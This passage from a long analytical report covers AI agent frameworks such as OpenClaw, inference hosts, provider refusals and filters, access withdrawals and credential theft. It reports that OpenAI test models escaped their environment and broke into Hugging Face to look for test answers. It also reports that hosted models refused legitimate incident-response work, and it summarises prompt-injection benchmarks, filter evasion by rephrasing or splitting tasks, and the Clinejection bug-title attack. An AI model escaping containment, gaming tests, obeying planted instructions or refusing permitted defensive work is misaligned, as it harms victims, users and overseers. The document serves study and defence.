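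By 1 December OpenRouter still had not named the three. It says only that it acted on the results of its own investigations, so they may not be the three hosts where Dragos found thieves. The research had also turned up hosts that appeared to ignore privacy settings. Without the names, someone with a direct account at one of these hosts has to rely on the host to tell them, and OpenRouter acknowledges that not all affected hosts have published anything. It links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI.

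Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly from four days in June and July, and kept them in a private online store. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for the store into public code. An outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider tested secrets found in the samples. Together AI could close the store but could not get back the copies already downloaded.

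The ZDR label had rested largely on trust, because OpenRouter shows each host's retention policy as described in the host's own terms, which are poor evidence of what its servers do. OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking network routes for hidden forwarding, and wants assurances and validation before it restores ZDR status to an endpoint. These are improvements, but unless customers change the default setting, OpenRouter may still send their requests to hosts that store data.

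Only the customer can finish the repair once a secret has leaked. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told its customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed, and to revoke it. An agent's operator therefore has to search the files, memory and tool results that went into the prompts, because the agent may have sent a password the operator never typed.

### Agents on home computers

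Hosts and packagers differ a good deal in what they can do about an unsafe agent.

| Party | Can see | Can stop | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company renting out a server | Network traffic and the customer's account | The server or its connections | Its image, for new servers |
| Managed agent service | Prompts, files and commands | Any customer's agent | The agent software, for all customers at once |
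| Packager, such as NVIDIA | Usually nothing on a running copy | Nothing on a running copy | Its installer and settings, if operators update |
| Inference host | Prompts and answers | Requests and accounts | Its own servers |
| Router, such as OpenRouter | Prompts, answers and the chosen host | Traffic to a host | Its selection of hosts |
| Operator at home | Everything on the machine, in principle | The whole agent | Its own copy, with enough skill |

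Running both the agent and the model at home keeps prompts away from all the outside companies in the table. Dragos recommends this only for the most sensitive work, partly because of the cost. The cheapest complete machine on its list is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. The owner also becomes responsible for securing it. The Canadian notice that covered NemoClaw also listed DGX Spark versions before 1.110.13. Hogue-Spears points out that running a model locally doesn't determine who can reach it. NemoClaw's users had kept their model at home, but a web page could still reach it.

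Moving an agent from a rented server to a home computer also leaves fewer outsiders who can step in. If an agent on a rented server harasses strangers, a victim can trace its address to the cloud company and complain, and the company can disconnect the server. A home computer's address leads to an internet provider, which can't control the machine or read most of its traffic, because it is encrypted. The provider could cut off the whole household, but the owner could take the laptop to a café and start the agent again. If the agent depends on a commercial model, the model's provider can still refuse its requests. If the model runs on the laptop too, stopping the agent is up to the owner.

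## Model refusals in tests and in two cyberattacks

A commercial model's refusals can stop an agent even if its operator ignores every update. They also stop people who have good reasons for asking, and in July 2026 they hindered a company's staff investigating a break-in.

### Where a refusal comes from

A developer can teach a model to refuse by training it on requests it should turn down. When a similar request arrives, the model writes an explanation instead of a tool call, so the framework has no command to run. Only the developer can retrain a commercial model, but anyone with enough skill and computing power can train a downloaded copy of an open-weight model to refuse less.

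A provider can also check requests and answers with a filter, a program outside the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, it added a filter that scans each request for high-risk cybersecurity content before the model can answer, according to AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI's filters also check the answer while the model is writing it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes a fast filter that scans every conversation and a second one, on the GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra, that monitors the model's internal activity. If the second filter detects a possible problem, it pauses the answer, and a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it. A provider can adjust a filter without retraining the model and can set it differently for different customers.

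The framework's approval step comes later and acts on the model's tool calls. The maintainers write this step, and the operator decides whether to use it.

Packagers sometimes add their own checks. KimiClaw, a version of OpenClaw from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, blocks messages that contain certain terms, such as the location of the file that lists a computer's user accounts. The sender sees only "Message sending failed" (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*). An attacker can avoid the blocked terms by describing the file differently. An administrator who uses one of them in an innocent question gets the same error.

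*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them, and 2.0 per cent with a level of access that removes the filter. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent. For requests like these, then, almost all refusals come from training, and removing the filter makes very little difference. The figures don't cover milder work, such as reading an attacker's logs, where the filter may matter much more.

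### What a provider can change and what it can see

Every customer's requests go to the provider's servers, so a change to a filter, including a mistaken one, can affect them all at once. AppSec Santa describes a user who asked Claude Code to analyse a worm that was attacking Claude Code. Anthropic's new filter blocked the request.

The provider also has to judge a request from its text, without seeing the machine or knowing who owns it. Administrators routinely list every account on a server, but attackers often do the same as a first step in a break-in. If someone splits a task between two providers, neither sees all of it, and an attacker can do this deliberately.

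Providers can make up for some of this by reviewing a user's requests together. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a user's behaviour can trigger an automated review of their other conversations, and sometimes a manual one, after which OpenAI may suspend or ban the user. The review can't cover requests the user sent to a competitor or to a model on their own computer.

### HarnessRisk: the same models in different frameworks

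Filters mostly target people who ask for something harmful, but a prompt injection can cause an agent to do harm even when its operator means well. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often this happened with 14 combinations of model and framework.

Each of their 128 test cases gives the agent an ordinary job in three messages from its owner and hides a harmful instruction in something the agent has to use, such as an email, a set-up guide or the description of a skill. The cases cover six phases of an agent's operation, from configuration to recovery after an incident. Every case runs in a sandbox with simulated accounts, payments and websites. The researchers ran each case three times with each combination, for a total of 5,376 runs if none failed. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged from the records whether the agent had finished its job, carried out the planted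 instruction, left a lasting change for the attacker, or identified the danger.

The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded. Hermes, from Nous Research, and Nanobot are open-source frameworks like OpenClaw.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
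| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

The safety ranking of the models changes with the framework. Of the four models tested on all three frameworks, GLM-5.2 was the safest on Nanobot, second on Hermes and third on OpenClaw, where attacks on it succeeded more than four times as often as on Nanobot. But Kimi K2.6 was the least safe on every framework, though only narrowly on Hermes, and MiniMax M3 always came first or second. An operator relying on a ranking from another framework would probably avoid the worst model but could easily miss the best one.

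The model averages run from 24 per cent for MiniMax M3 to 67 per cent for Kimi K2.6, a gap of 43 points. Over the same four models, the framework averages are 33 per cent for Nanobot, 42 for Hermes and 55 for OpenClaw, a gap of 22 points. The choice of model therefore mattered about twice as much as the choice of framework. This comparison is rough because it covers so few of each, and one more model or framework could change the ratio considerably.

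The maintainers of a framework still have a good deal of influence, since all four models were safer on Nanobot than on OpenClaw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M3 also finished fewer of their ordinary jobs on Nanobot, by 12 to 15 percentage points, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to do harm. But GLM-5.2 lost only about two points, and MiniMax M3 on Hermes finished 96.1 per cent of its jobs with one of the lowest attack rates, so an agent can evidently ignore a planted instruction and still finish its job.

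The agent often recognised an attack but still carried it out. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified the danger in 92.2 per cent of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7 per cent, so both must have happened in at least 46.9 per cent of runs. In some of these, the agent's warning may have come too late. In others, a framework that paused for the operator's confirmation after such a warning might have prevented the harm, and its maintainers could add that pause without the model provider's help.

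On all three frameworks, attacks succeeded most often in the configuration phase. For example, an operator might ask the agent to set up a connection by following a guide that also tells it to weaken a security setting. Bai and colleagues explain that these attacks change sensitive settings within work the operator has authorised. The model can easily treat such a change as part of the job. A model provider would find it hard to train the model to refuse these changes without also making it refuse ordinary set-up work. It would be simpler for the framework to require a person's approval for any change to its own security settings.

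The two American models were tested only on OpenClaw, so how they would do on other frameworks is unknown. GPT-5.5 did worse than three of the four Chinese models. Claude Opus 4.7 came second to MiniMax M3 but finished only 75.0 per cent of its jobs, the lowest share of any combination of model and framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

### OpenClaw and its commercial versions

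Wang, Gao and colleagues, at Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom, published their evaluation in April. They tested OpenClaw and five products built on it, using 205 attack entries in 13 categories, from scouting a target to disrupting a business. They mainly checked whether an agent would carry out an attacker's requests, some of which were encoded or presented as debugging.

QClaw, Tencent's version of OpenClaw, carried out 113 of the 205 attacks, or 55.1 per cent. The table gives success rates for categories where the products differed most clearly or did particularly badly.

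| Product | Model | Attack success in selected categories |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4-Mini | Reconnaissance 71.4%, data theft 0%, obtaining attack resources 0% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi-K2.5 | Credential theft 28.6%, data theft 20.0%, obtaining attack resources 14.3%, spreading to other machines 8.3% |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot AI) | Kimi-K2.5 | Spreading to other machines 66.7%, obtaining attack resources 57.1% |
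| QClaw (Tencent) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Credential theft 85.7%, data theft 80.0% |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu AI) | GLM-4.6V | Obtaining attack resources 71.4%, gaining higher privileges 70.0% |

In the first two rows, OpenClaw never sent stolen data out with GPT-5.4-Mini, but it did in a fifth of the attempts with Kimi-K2.5. An operator can switch from either model to the other without involving anyone else.

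KimiClaw uses the same model as OpenClaw in the second row, but it spread to other machines eight times as often. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework, such as how persistently it carries on with a task of many steps. This is the best evidence in their evaluation that a packager's choices matter, because the model is the same and KimiClaw even has an additional word filter. But each category is so small that the two percentages would fit one and eight successes in twelve attempts, so the exact ratio means little. The machines the two products ran on may also have differed. If the fault is in what Moonshot added, Moonshot can fix it but OpenClaw's maintainers can't. Moonshot also makes the model and hosts the cloud version of KimiClaw, so it could change either for all its cloud customers at once.

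QClaw's 55.1 per cent is harder to attribute to any one party because the product combined OpenClaw's code, Tencent's changes and an older Anthropic model. To find out which of the three was most responsible, a researcher would have to run the same Claude model in an unmodified OpenClaw, and then a different model in QClaw.

All the products were weak against reconnaissance attacks, which involved scouting a network or listing accounts. These attacks succeeded more than 65 per cent of the time on average, and even the cautious GPT-5.4-Mini helped with most of them. Administrators make the same kinds of requests every day. A provider could lower the success rate by refusing more of them, but honest customers would then lose part of what they use an agent for.

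### Hugging Face's attack logs

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, ran into this problem during a real attack. An AI agent was active in its systems from 9 to 13 July 2026, and its staff wanted a model to help them work out what the agent had done. The attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

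The staff first sent the material, which included large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, to commercial models over APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines. With it, they did in hours what would usually have taken days, and the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed inside the company.

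Hugging Face did not at first say which models had refused. On 27 July it published a second account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Citing that account, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they "refused a large part of that work". They presumably helped with the rest. OpenAI (2026) independently confirms part of this, that Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

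OpenAI was in a position to know this because its own models carried out the attack. It had been testing how well several of them could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. For the test, it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it applies to customers. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that connected the test environment to the outside, used it to escape, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

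The attacker was using neither a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules nor an open-weight model without rules, the two possibilities Hugging Face had considered, so the case is poor evidence of how easily criminals get around refusals. It does show an imbalance, because the attacking models had their provider's permission to hack in a test that was supposed to stay contained, while the defenders had to deal with safeguards designed for unknown users.

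In Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a company in the middle of an attack can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious code "or getting your account flagged". Flagging is a serious worry because a suspension would stop all of a customer's work with the model, not only the refused request. Delangue's business depends on open models, which gives him a reason to stress their advantages. In its written disclosure, the company is more restrained. It calls the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and gives no figure for the time lost to the refusals.

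Few victims could quickly copy what Hugging Face did, because it already had the machines and staff to run a large model. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advises companies to choose and test an open-weight model before they need one. He doesn't think it's safe to rely on asking a provider for an exception during an attack. This is good advice for companies that can afford it, but it means that defenders, as attackers would, move to a model that nobody else can make refuse.

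### The refusals reported at OpenCode

OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent that competes with Claude Code. On the night of 16 October, attackers broke into an older system belonging to its online platform, exposing some users' API keys. When OpenCode's team used AI models to respond to the attack, it reportedly also ran into refusals until it obtained special access.

This case is much less well documented than Hugging Face's, which two detailed accounts confirm. The company's public statement, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), covers the breach and the emails to affected users. Co-founder Dax Raad's quoted remarks are about which keys were exposed. Neither mentions a refusal. If the story is right, the special access is the more useful part, because it would mean that a provider can lift a refusal for one customer during an incident.

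### Why providers refuse and whom they exempt

Anthropic separates two kinds of request. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an earlier description of its filter, lists work with little or no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic blocks this work by default and doesn't unblock it through its ordinary application process. The other kind is high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do. The provider often can't tell from the request which of them is asking, so it has to find out who the customer is.

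The US government has also given providers a reason to be strict. According to Forlini, the Trump administration invoked export controls in June to stop Anthropic from distributing two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on hacking. A month later David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, cited Hugging Face's experience as proof that such safeguards hurt American defenders. A provider that responded to Sacks by loosening its filter for everyone would have risked another order like the one in June.

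The companies have responded by loosening refusals only for vetted customers. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme for trusted defenders, called Daybreak, within days of the attack. On 10 August it expanded the programme to two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filter from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for work including malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, for customers whose authorised work includes developing attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models, so Hugging Face's trouble was not unusual.

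OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry more risk, from misuse or from their own behaviour, as its July test had shown. It verifies customers' identities, monitors their use and requires individual members to sign in with a hardware security key. It also urges customers who use Codex, its own agent, to turn on a step that reviews risky actions before they run. Because OpenAI makes both the model and the framework, it can move part of the refusal from the model to the framework. A customer who connects the same model to OpenClaw has to set up an equivalent check, and OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default.

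According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the programme has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis and is open to individuals and organisations. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, need the second level. The third is for testing critical infrastructure such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's models may still refuse some permitted work, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies.

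How useful this access is during an attack depends on how quickly a company is approved. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* aimed for a decision within seven business days, longer than the whole intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic has since cut the target for Defense Access to two days, but Hugging Face's analysis took only hours once it had a model that would do the work. On some products, an administrator also has to assign access to the right people before it takes effect. A company that applies only after it finds an intruder will probably need another model while it waits.

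People who use a model through another company's product also depend on that company. In *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that Anthropic's filter blocked most of their prompts. They applied to Anthropic for an exemption, and Anthropic told them to ask Cursor. A reply said Cursor was still working on the feature and would offer it to enterprise teams first. Anthropic's exemption programme now covers third-party products, but customers still need an enrolment link from the product's maker.

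Self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw commonly connect to a model with an API key, a long password that may stay the same for months. Thieves can use a stolen key until somebody cancels it, and a key that lets them use a model with fewer refusals would be especially valuable to them. Anthropic therefore limits keys used for Defense Access to seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept them for this purpose. Operators who connect through Anthropic's API will have to switch to short-lived credentials. If their framework doesn't support these, its maintainers will have to add support before those operators can use the access Anthropic has approved.

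## Anthropic's withdrawal of subscription access from OpenClaw

A model provider can also stop serving an agent altogether. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people run OpenClaw on an ordinary Claude subscription. Its stated reasons were capacity and cost, not safety. But the change reached OpenClaw's users far faster than the January security patch had.

### The end of flat-rate access

Anthropic sells access to Claude in two ways. Subscribers pay a fixed price of $20 to $200 a month, depending on the plan, for use up to a limit. API customers pay for every token they send and receive. When a subscriber signs in, Anthropic issues a login token, a kind of temporary password that other programs can also use. Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* reports that a significant share of OpenClaw's users had been running their agents on these login tokens for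 months. Anthropic's terms for developers bar outside products from offering subscription logins without its approval, and in April it began to enforce the rule.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced the change late on Friday 3 April, and it took effect at noon Pacific time the next day, giving most subscribers less than a day's notice. Steinberger had known for longer. He and the investor Dave Morin had asked Anthropic for gentler terms and, by their own account, won a one-week delay, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). In a customer email quoted in TechDaily's *Anthropic's Claude Code to Charge Extra for OpenClaw Usage*, Anthropic wrote that it would apply the policy to OpenClaw first and soon to all third-party frameworks.

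Cherny explained that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". A person in a chat window stops to read and think, but an agent can call the model day and night, resending much of the conversation each time. The Next Web estimates that one busy OpenClaw agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of API access in a day, though that must be an extreme case. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who calls himself a demanding user puts his own cost at $25 to $50 a day. Even that is $750 to $1,500 a month, about four to seven times the price of the largest plan.

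Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI seven weeks earlier, suspected another motive. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then acting to "lock out open source". Claude Code stayed in the subscriptions, although people can run it heavily too. However, Anthropic controls how often Claude Code calls the model and how much text it sends, which it can't do for OpenClaw. Cost is enough to explain the decision, and the policy covered every outside framework, which fits a cost motive better than a grudge against OpenClaw. Anthropic still gained a competitive advantage, because its own tools were now the only approved way to run an agent on Claude at a flat price.

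Subscribers could pay extra to keep using Claude with OpenClaw, either through separately billed "extra usage" or with an API key. Anthropic gave each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, valid until 17 April, and a discount of up to 30 per cent on usage bought in advance. On the API, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. A task that sent 200,000 tokens and received 10,000 would cost $0.75, within The Next Web's estimate of $0.50 to $2 per task.

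OpenAI stood to gain from the change, because OpenClaw users who wanted a flat price could switch to its subscriptions. OpenClaw's maintainers tell users in their set-up guide that OpenAI permits the use of its subscriptions in outside tools, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in February to keep supporting OpenClaw. In Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*, a former employee of several AI companies said that Anthropic emphasised efficiency, while people at OpenAI assumed that Altman could always raise more money for computing.

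### How a provider recognises a framework

To enforce its policy, Anthropic had to distinguish OpenClaw's requests from those of its own applications. The credential sent with a request shows which customer is paying and on which plan, so a provider can skip this check for requests made with an API key. Requests also usually carry a label naming the program that sent them, much as a browser identifies itself to a website. This label can be false, because anyone can edit open-source code to give another program's name.

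The prompt is harder to disguise. A provider that knows the base text OpenClaw's maintainers write can search for it across all its accounts. An operator could rewrite the text, but the model needs much of it to use the tools properly, and the next update might restore the original. Requests sent at regular intervals through the night also suggest an automated agent, since few people type that way.

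Each of these signs can mislead. If a provider searched only for the word "OpenClaw", it would also catch a programmer using Claude Code to fix a bug in OpenClaw. Combining several signs reduces such mistakes. Axios reports that Steinberger shared workarounds after the change, but a subscriber who disguises an agent's traffic risks losing the whole account.

Providers could use the same methods to speed up patching. The maintainers cannot block copies of OpenClaw that have a known critical flaw, but if OpenClaw put its version number in every request, a provider could refuse requests from those copies until their operators updated. Some operators would fake the number, but those who had forgotten to update would notice that their agent had stopped working.

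### Who lost access and where they went

The cut-off took effect without any action by operators, whereas most exposed agents still lacked OpenClaw's January patch eleven days after its release. It applied to every OpenClaw agent on a Claude subscription, but outsiders can't tell how many there were. The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running agents, but this matches a February count of agents visible from the internet, some of which must have used other models or API keys.

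The withdrawal also did not distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. The Forrester analyst, who used his agent as an exercise coach and to organise his family's commitments, lost flat-rate access on the same terms as anyone using an agent to send spam. A spammer willing to pay API prices could have kept using Claude.

The analyst kept his subscription for serious coding but used OpenRouter to redirect his agent's requests to Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The switch cut his costs about twentyfold.

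The change may have made his agent less safe. In the HarnessRisk tests on OpenClaw, planted instructions succeeded far more often with the later Kimi K2.6 than with Claude Opus 4.7. His prompts now also pass through OpenRouter to an inference host, and Dragos later found thieves inside three such hosts. If many subscribers made the same switch, a decision meant to save computing capacity moved many agents to models that attackers can manipulate more easily.

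### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

OpenAI gave much more warning when it decided to withdraw its models from the coding tool Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) to stop supplying models on 12 November. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most OpenAI's contract allowed. Cursor would also receive no future models, including the then unreleased Astra.

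OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It noted that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. The contract let OpenAI cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner, so OpenAI had to decide before it could see how SpaceX would run Cursor.

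Safety had a small part in this argument. OpenAI wrote that it relies on custom contracts with large partners partly to provide for "safety at scale", but it did not accuse Cursor of unsafe use. Competition was at least as important. The research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal made access to models "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Within hours of the notice, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, so most of its customers would have noticed little.

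OpenAI temporarily extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports stronger protections on how the models and their outputs can be used. The tool also gets Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. If the talks had failed, developers could still have connected the editor to OpenAI's models with their own API keys at standard prices, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*.

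OpenAI therefore obtained new conditions without any developer losing access. It could do so because SpaceX is a single company that can sign a contract and make its product comply. The maintainers of an open-source framework can't make that commitment for everyone who runs it. For example, OpenClaw's maintainers could promise Anthropic that the official version would call the model less often, but they could not make thousands of independent operators do the same.

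### Bans for abuse

When a provider withdraws access for safety reasons, it usually bans particular accounts. It first has to work out what a customer is doing, which takes longer than recognising which program the customer is using. Staff or automated systems look for harmful requests, compare the customer's conversations, and search for other accounts that share payment details or network addresses.

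In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of one such investigation. In mid-September its staff had noticed suspicious activity, which they attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built its own attack framework around Claude Code, used it against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. It got past the model's refusals by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

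These bans were much more precise than the April cut-off because they targeted the people carrying out the attack. They were also slower, and came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into. The attackers kept their framework, which Anthropic could not change, and they could in principle have connected it to another model.

Anthropic could not have seen them do so. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary of the company's findings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models. More skilled attackers may choose other providers or open-source models to avoid detection, so Anthropic's reports probably understate what the most capable ones do. Spreading an agent's work over several providers also limits what each provider can see, as it did for the operator of an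 agent that attacked a software maintainer.

### Resold access and open-weight models

By autumn 2026 attackers had plenty of alternatives to an account in their own name. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers increasingly delegating work to machines across many sectors. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security testers originally built such frameworks to examine defences. Artex, which the NCSC named as the most prominent, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

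An illegal reseller passes its customers' requests to a provider through accounts it controls, which it may have opened in bulk or taken over with stolen keys. The provider can't easily tell apart the customers behind each account. If the provider bans one account, the reseller can move its customers to another, possibly without their noticing. But their requests all reach the provider's model, so the model's training and filters can still stop them.

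Moving to an open-weight model takes the attacker out of the original provider's reach altogether.

| What a banned attacker does next | What the ban achieves | Who can still refuse requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opens another account | A delay, until the provider links the two | The same provider |
| Buys access from a reseller | Little, unless the provider finds the reseller's accounts | The same provider |
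| Moves to another commercial model | The loss of one model | The new provider |
| Rents an open-weight model | The loss of one model | The inference host |
| Runs an open-weight model at home | The loss of one model | Nobody outside |

How much an attacker loses by switching depends on how good the alternatives are. Lawfare, an online magazine on security and law, cites an independent evaluation that found Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kimi 2.5 came out in January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. By July, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), open-weight models were approaching the leading American models in hacking ability, and underground markets were selling modified models and ready-made hacking services.

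The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capabilities. An attacker who only wants to break into badly maintained systems may therefore lose little by using a weaker model. Bans are more effective against attackers who need the best available model to find unknown flaws.

The NCSC's finding does not prove that bans have failed, however. Attackers might use illegal resellers because providers keep closing their accounts, or because resold access is cheap. The NCSC's statement doesn't include the number of attackers who had first tried an ordinary account, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

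### The case for separating agents from model companies

Being able to switch models easily weakens a ban, but it also protects ordinary users from a provider's commercial decisions. FitzGerald (2026), who has worked on competition policy at the Open Markets Institute, argues in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* that users should be able to choose an agent and a model separately. FitzGerald points out that an OpenClaw user can change models with a one-line command. The agent keeps its memories in files that people can read and edit, and its connections to email and calendars survive the change.

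FitzGerald worries most about one company supplying everything. An agent learns its user's habits, so leaving becomes harder the longer someone stays. The company can also use what the agent learns for advertising, or steer the user towards its own products. Google received a €2.4 billion fine for placing rival shopping services below its own in search results. FitzGerald thinks an agent could do something similar less visibly, because it often presents one recommendation where a search engine shows a page of them.

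The Forrester analyst's experience supports this argument. When Anthropic changed its terms overnight, he kept his agent and paid less. If he had built the same assistant inside a provider's own product, he might have had to accept the new price or rebuild it elsewhere.

FitzGerald concedes that separate parts make security harder to manage and leave users with more of the responsibility. His advice to rotate between providers, so that none accumulates a complete record of a person's activity, creates a more serious conflict. Rotation protects privacy, but it also hides the pattern that a provider needs to see before it can ban an abuser, because a provider can't follow abusers across their conversations without being able to follow honest customers too.

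Separation also gives users less independence than it may seem. The analyst considered running a model at home, but the Apple computer with enough memory had a waiting list of about five months. He rented a model through OpenRouter instead, which made him dependent on other companies' decisions. Messaging companies can also withdraw access. Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp until the Italian competition authority and the European Commission intervened. FitzGerald concludes that open agents will not be a real alternative unless regulators make the large platforms give them access.

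He also wants users to have the right to export their memories and chat histories in a standard format. That would make it easier to leave a closed product, but it would have done little for the people who received Anthropic's email in April, because their files were already on their own machines. They needed more time, which a minimum notice period for changes to price or commercial terms would have given them. Such a rule could exempt bans for abuse, so that a provider could still close an attacker's account at once.

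## Stolen credentials at Cline and OpenCode

Anthropic could cut off OpenClaw's subscribers in a day because it had issued the login tokens their agents were using. Credentials like these give an agent most of its access, letting it read a mailbox, call a model or publish software in somebody's name. Deleting a file that contains a credential doesn't disable stolen copies. Only the service that issued the credential can make it stop working everywhere, because that service checks each credential against its own records.

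Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security adviser, warned that a thief with an agent's credentials could message the operator's contacts as the operator and copy data out through the agent's existing connections (Krebs on Security, 2026). This can be hard to spot because outsiders would see what looks like the agent's normal traffic.

The party that loses a credential is often not the one that issued it. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, tells users that any Cline key they delete stops working immediately. But Cline published its own software with tokens from other issuers, and in February 2026 it failed to cancel one of them.

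### The warning Cline missed

Developers use Cline inside a code editor or from the command line. They install the command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up Anthropic's Claude Code to sort bug reports on their GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent reading it could run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed in *Clinejection* that a prompt injection in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The attacker could then reach the tokens Cline used to publish its software. When Khan tried this on a copy of the project, the model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed the planted instruction every time.

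The timeline below comes mainly from Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) and from the messages Cline sent to Khan. The security firm Grith, which Krebs on Security cites, identified the planted bug report of 28 January. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records when an outside company detected the bad release.

| Date (2026, Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw to Cline, privately through GitHub and by email |
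| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times, once writing to the chief executive, and gets only a ticket number |
| 28 January | Somebody files a bug report containing a planted instruction |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly releases fail in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; within 30 minutes Cline removes the vulnerable automation and starts replacing its tokens |
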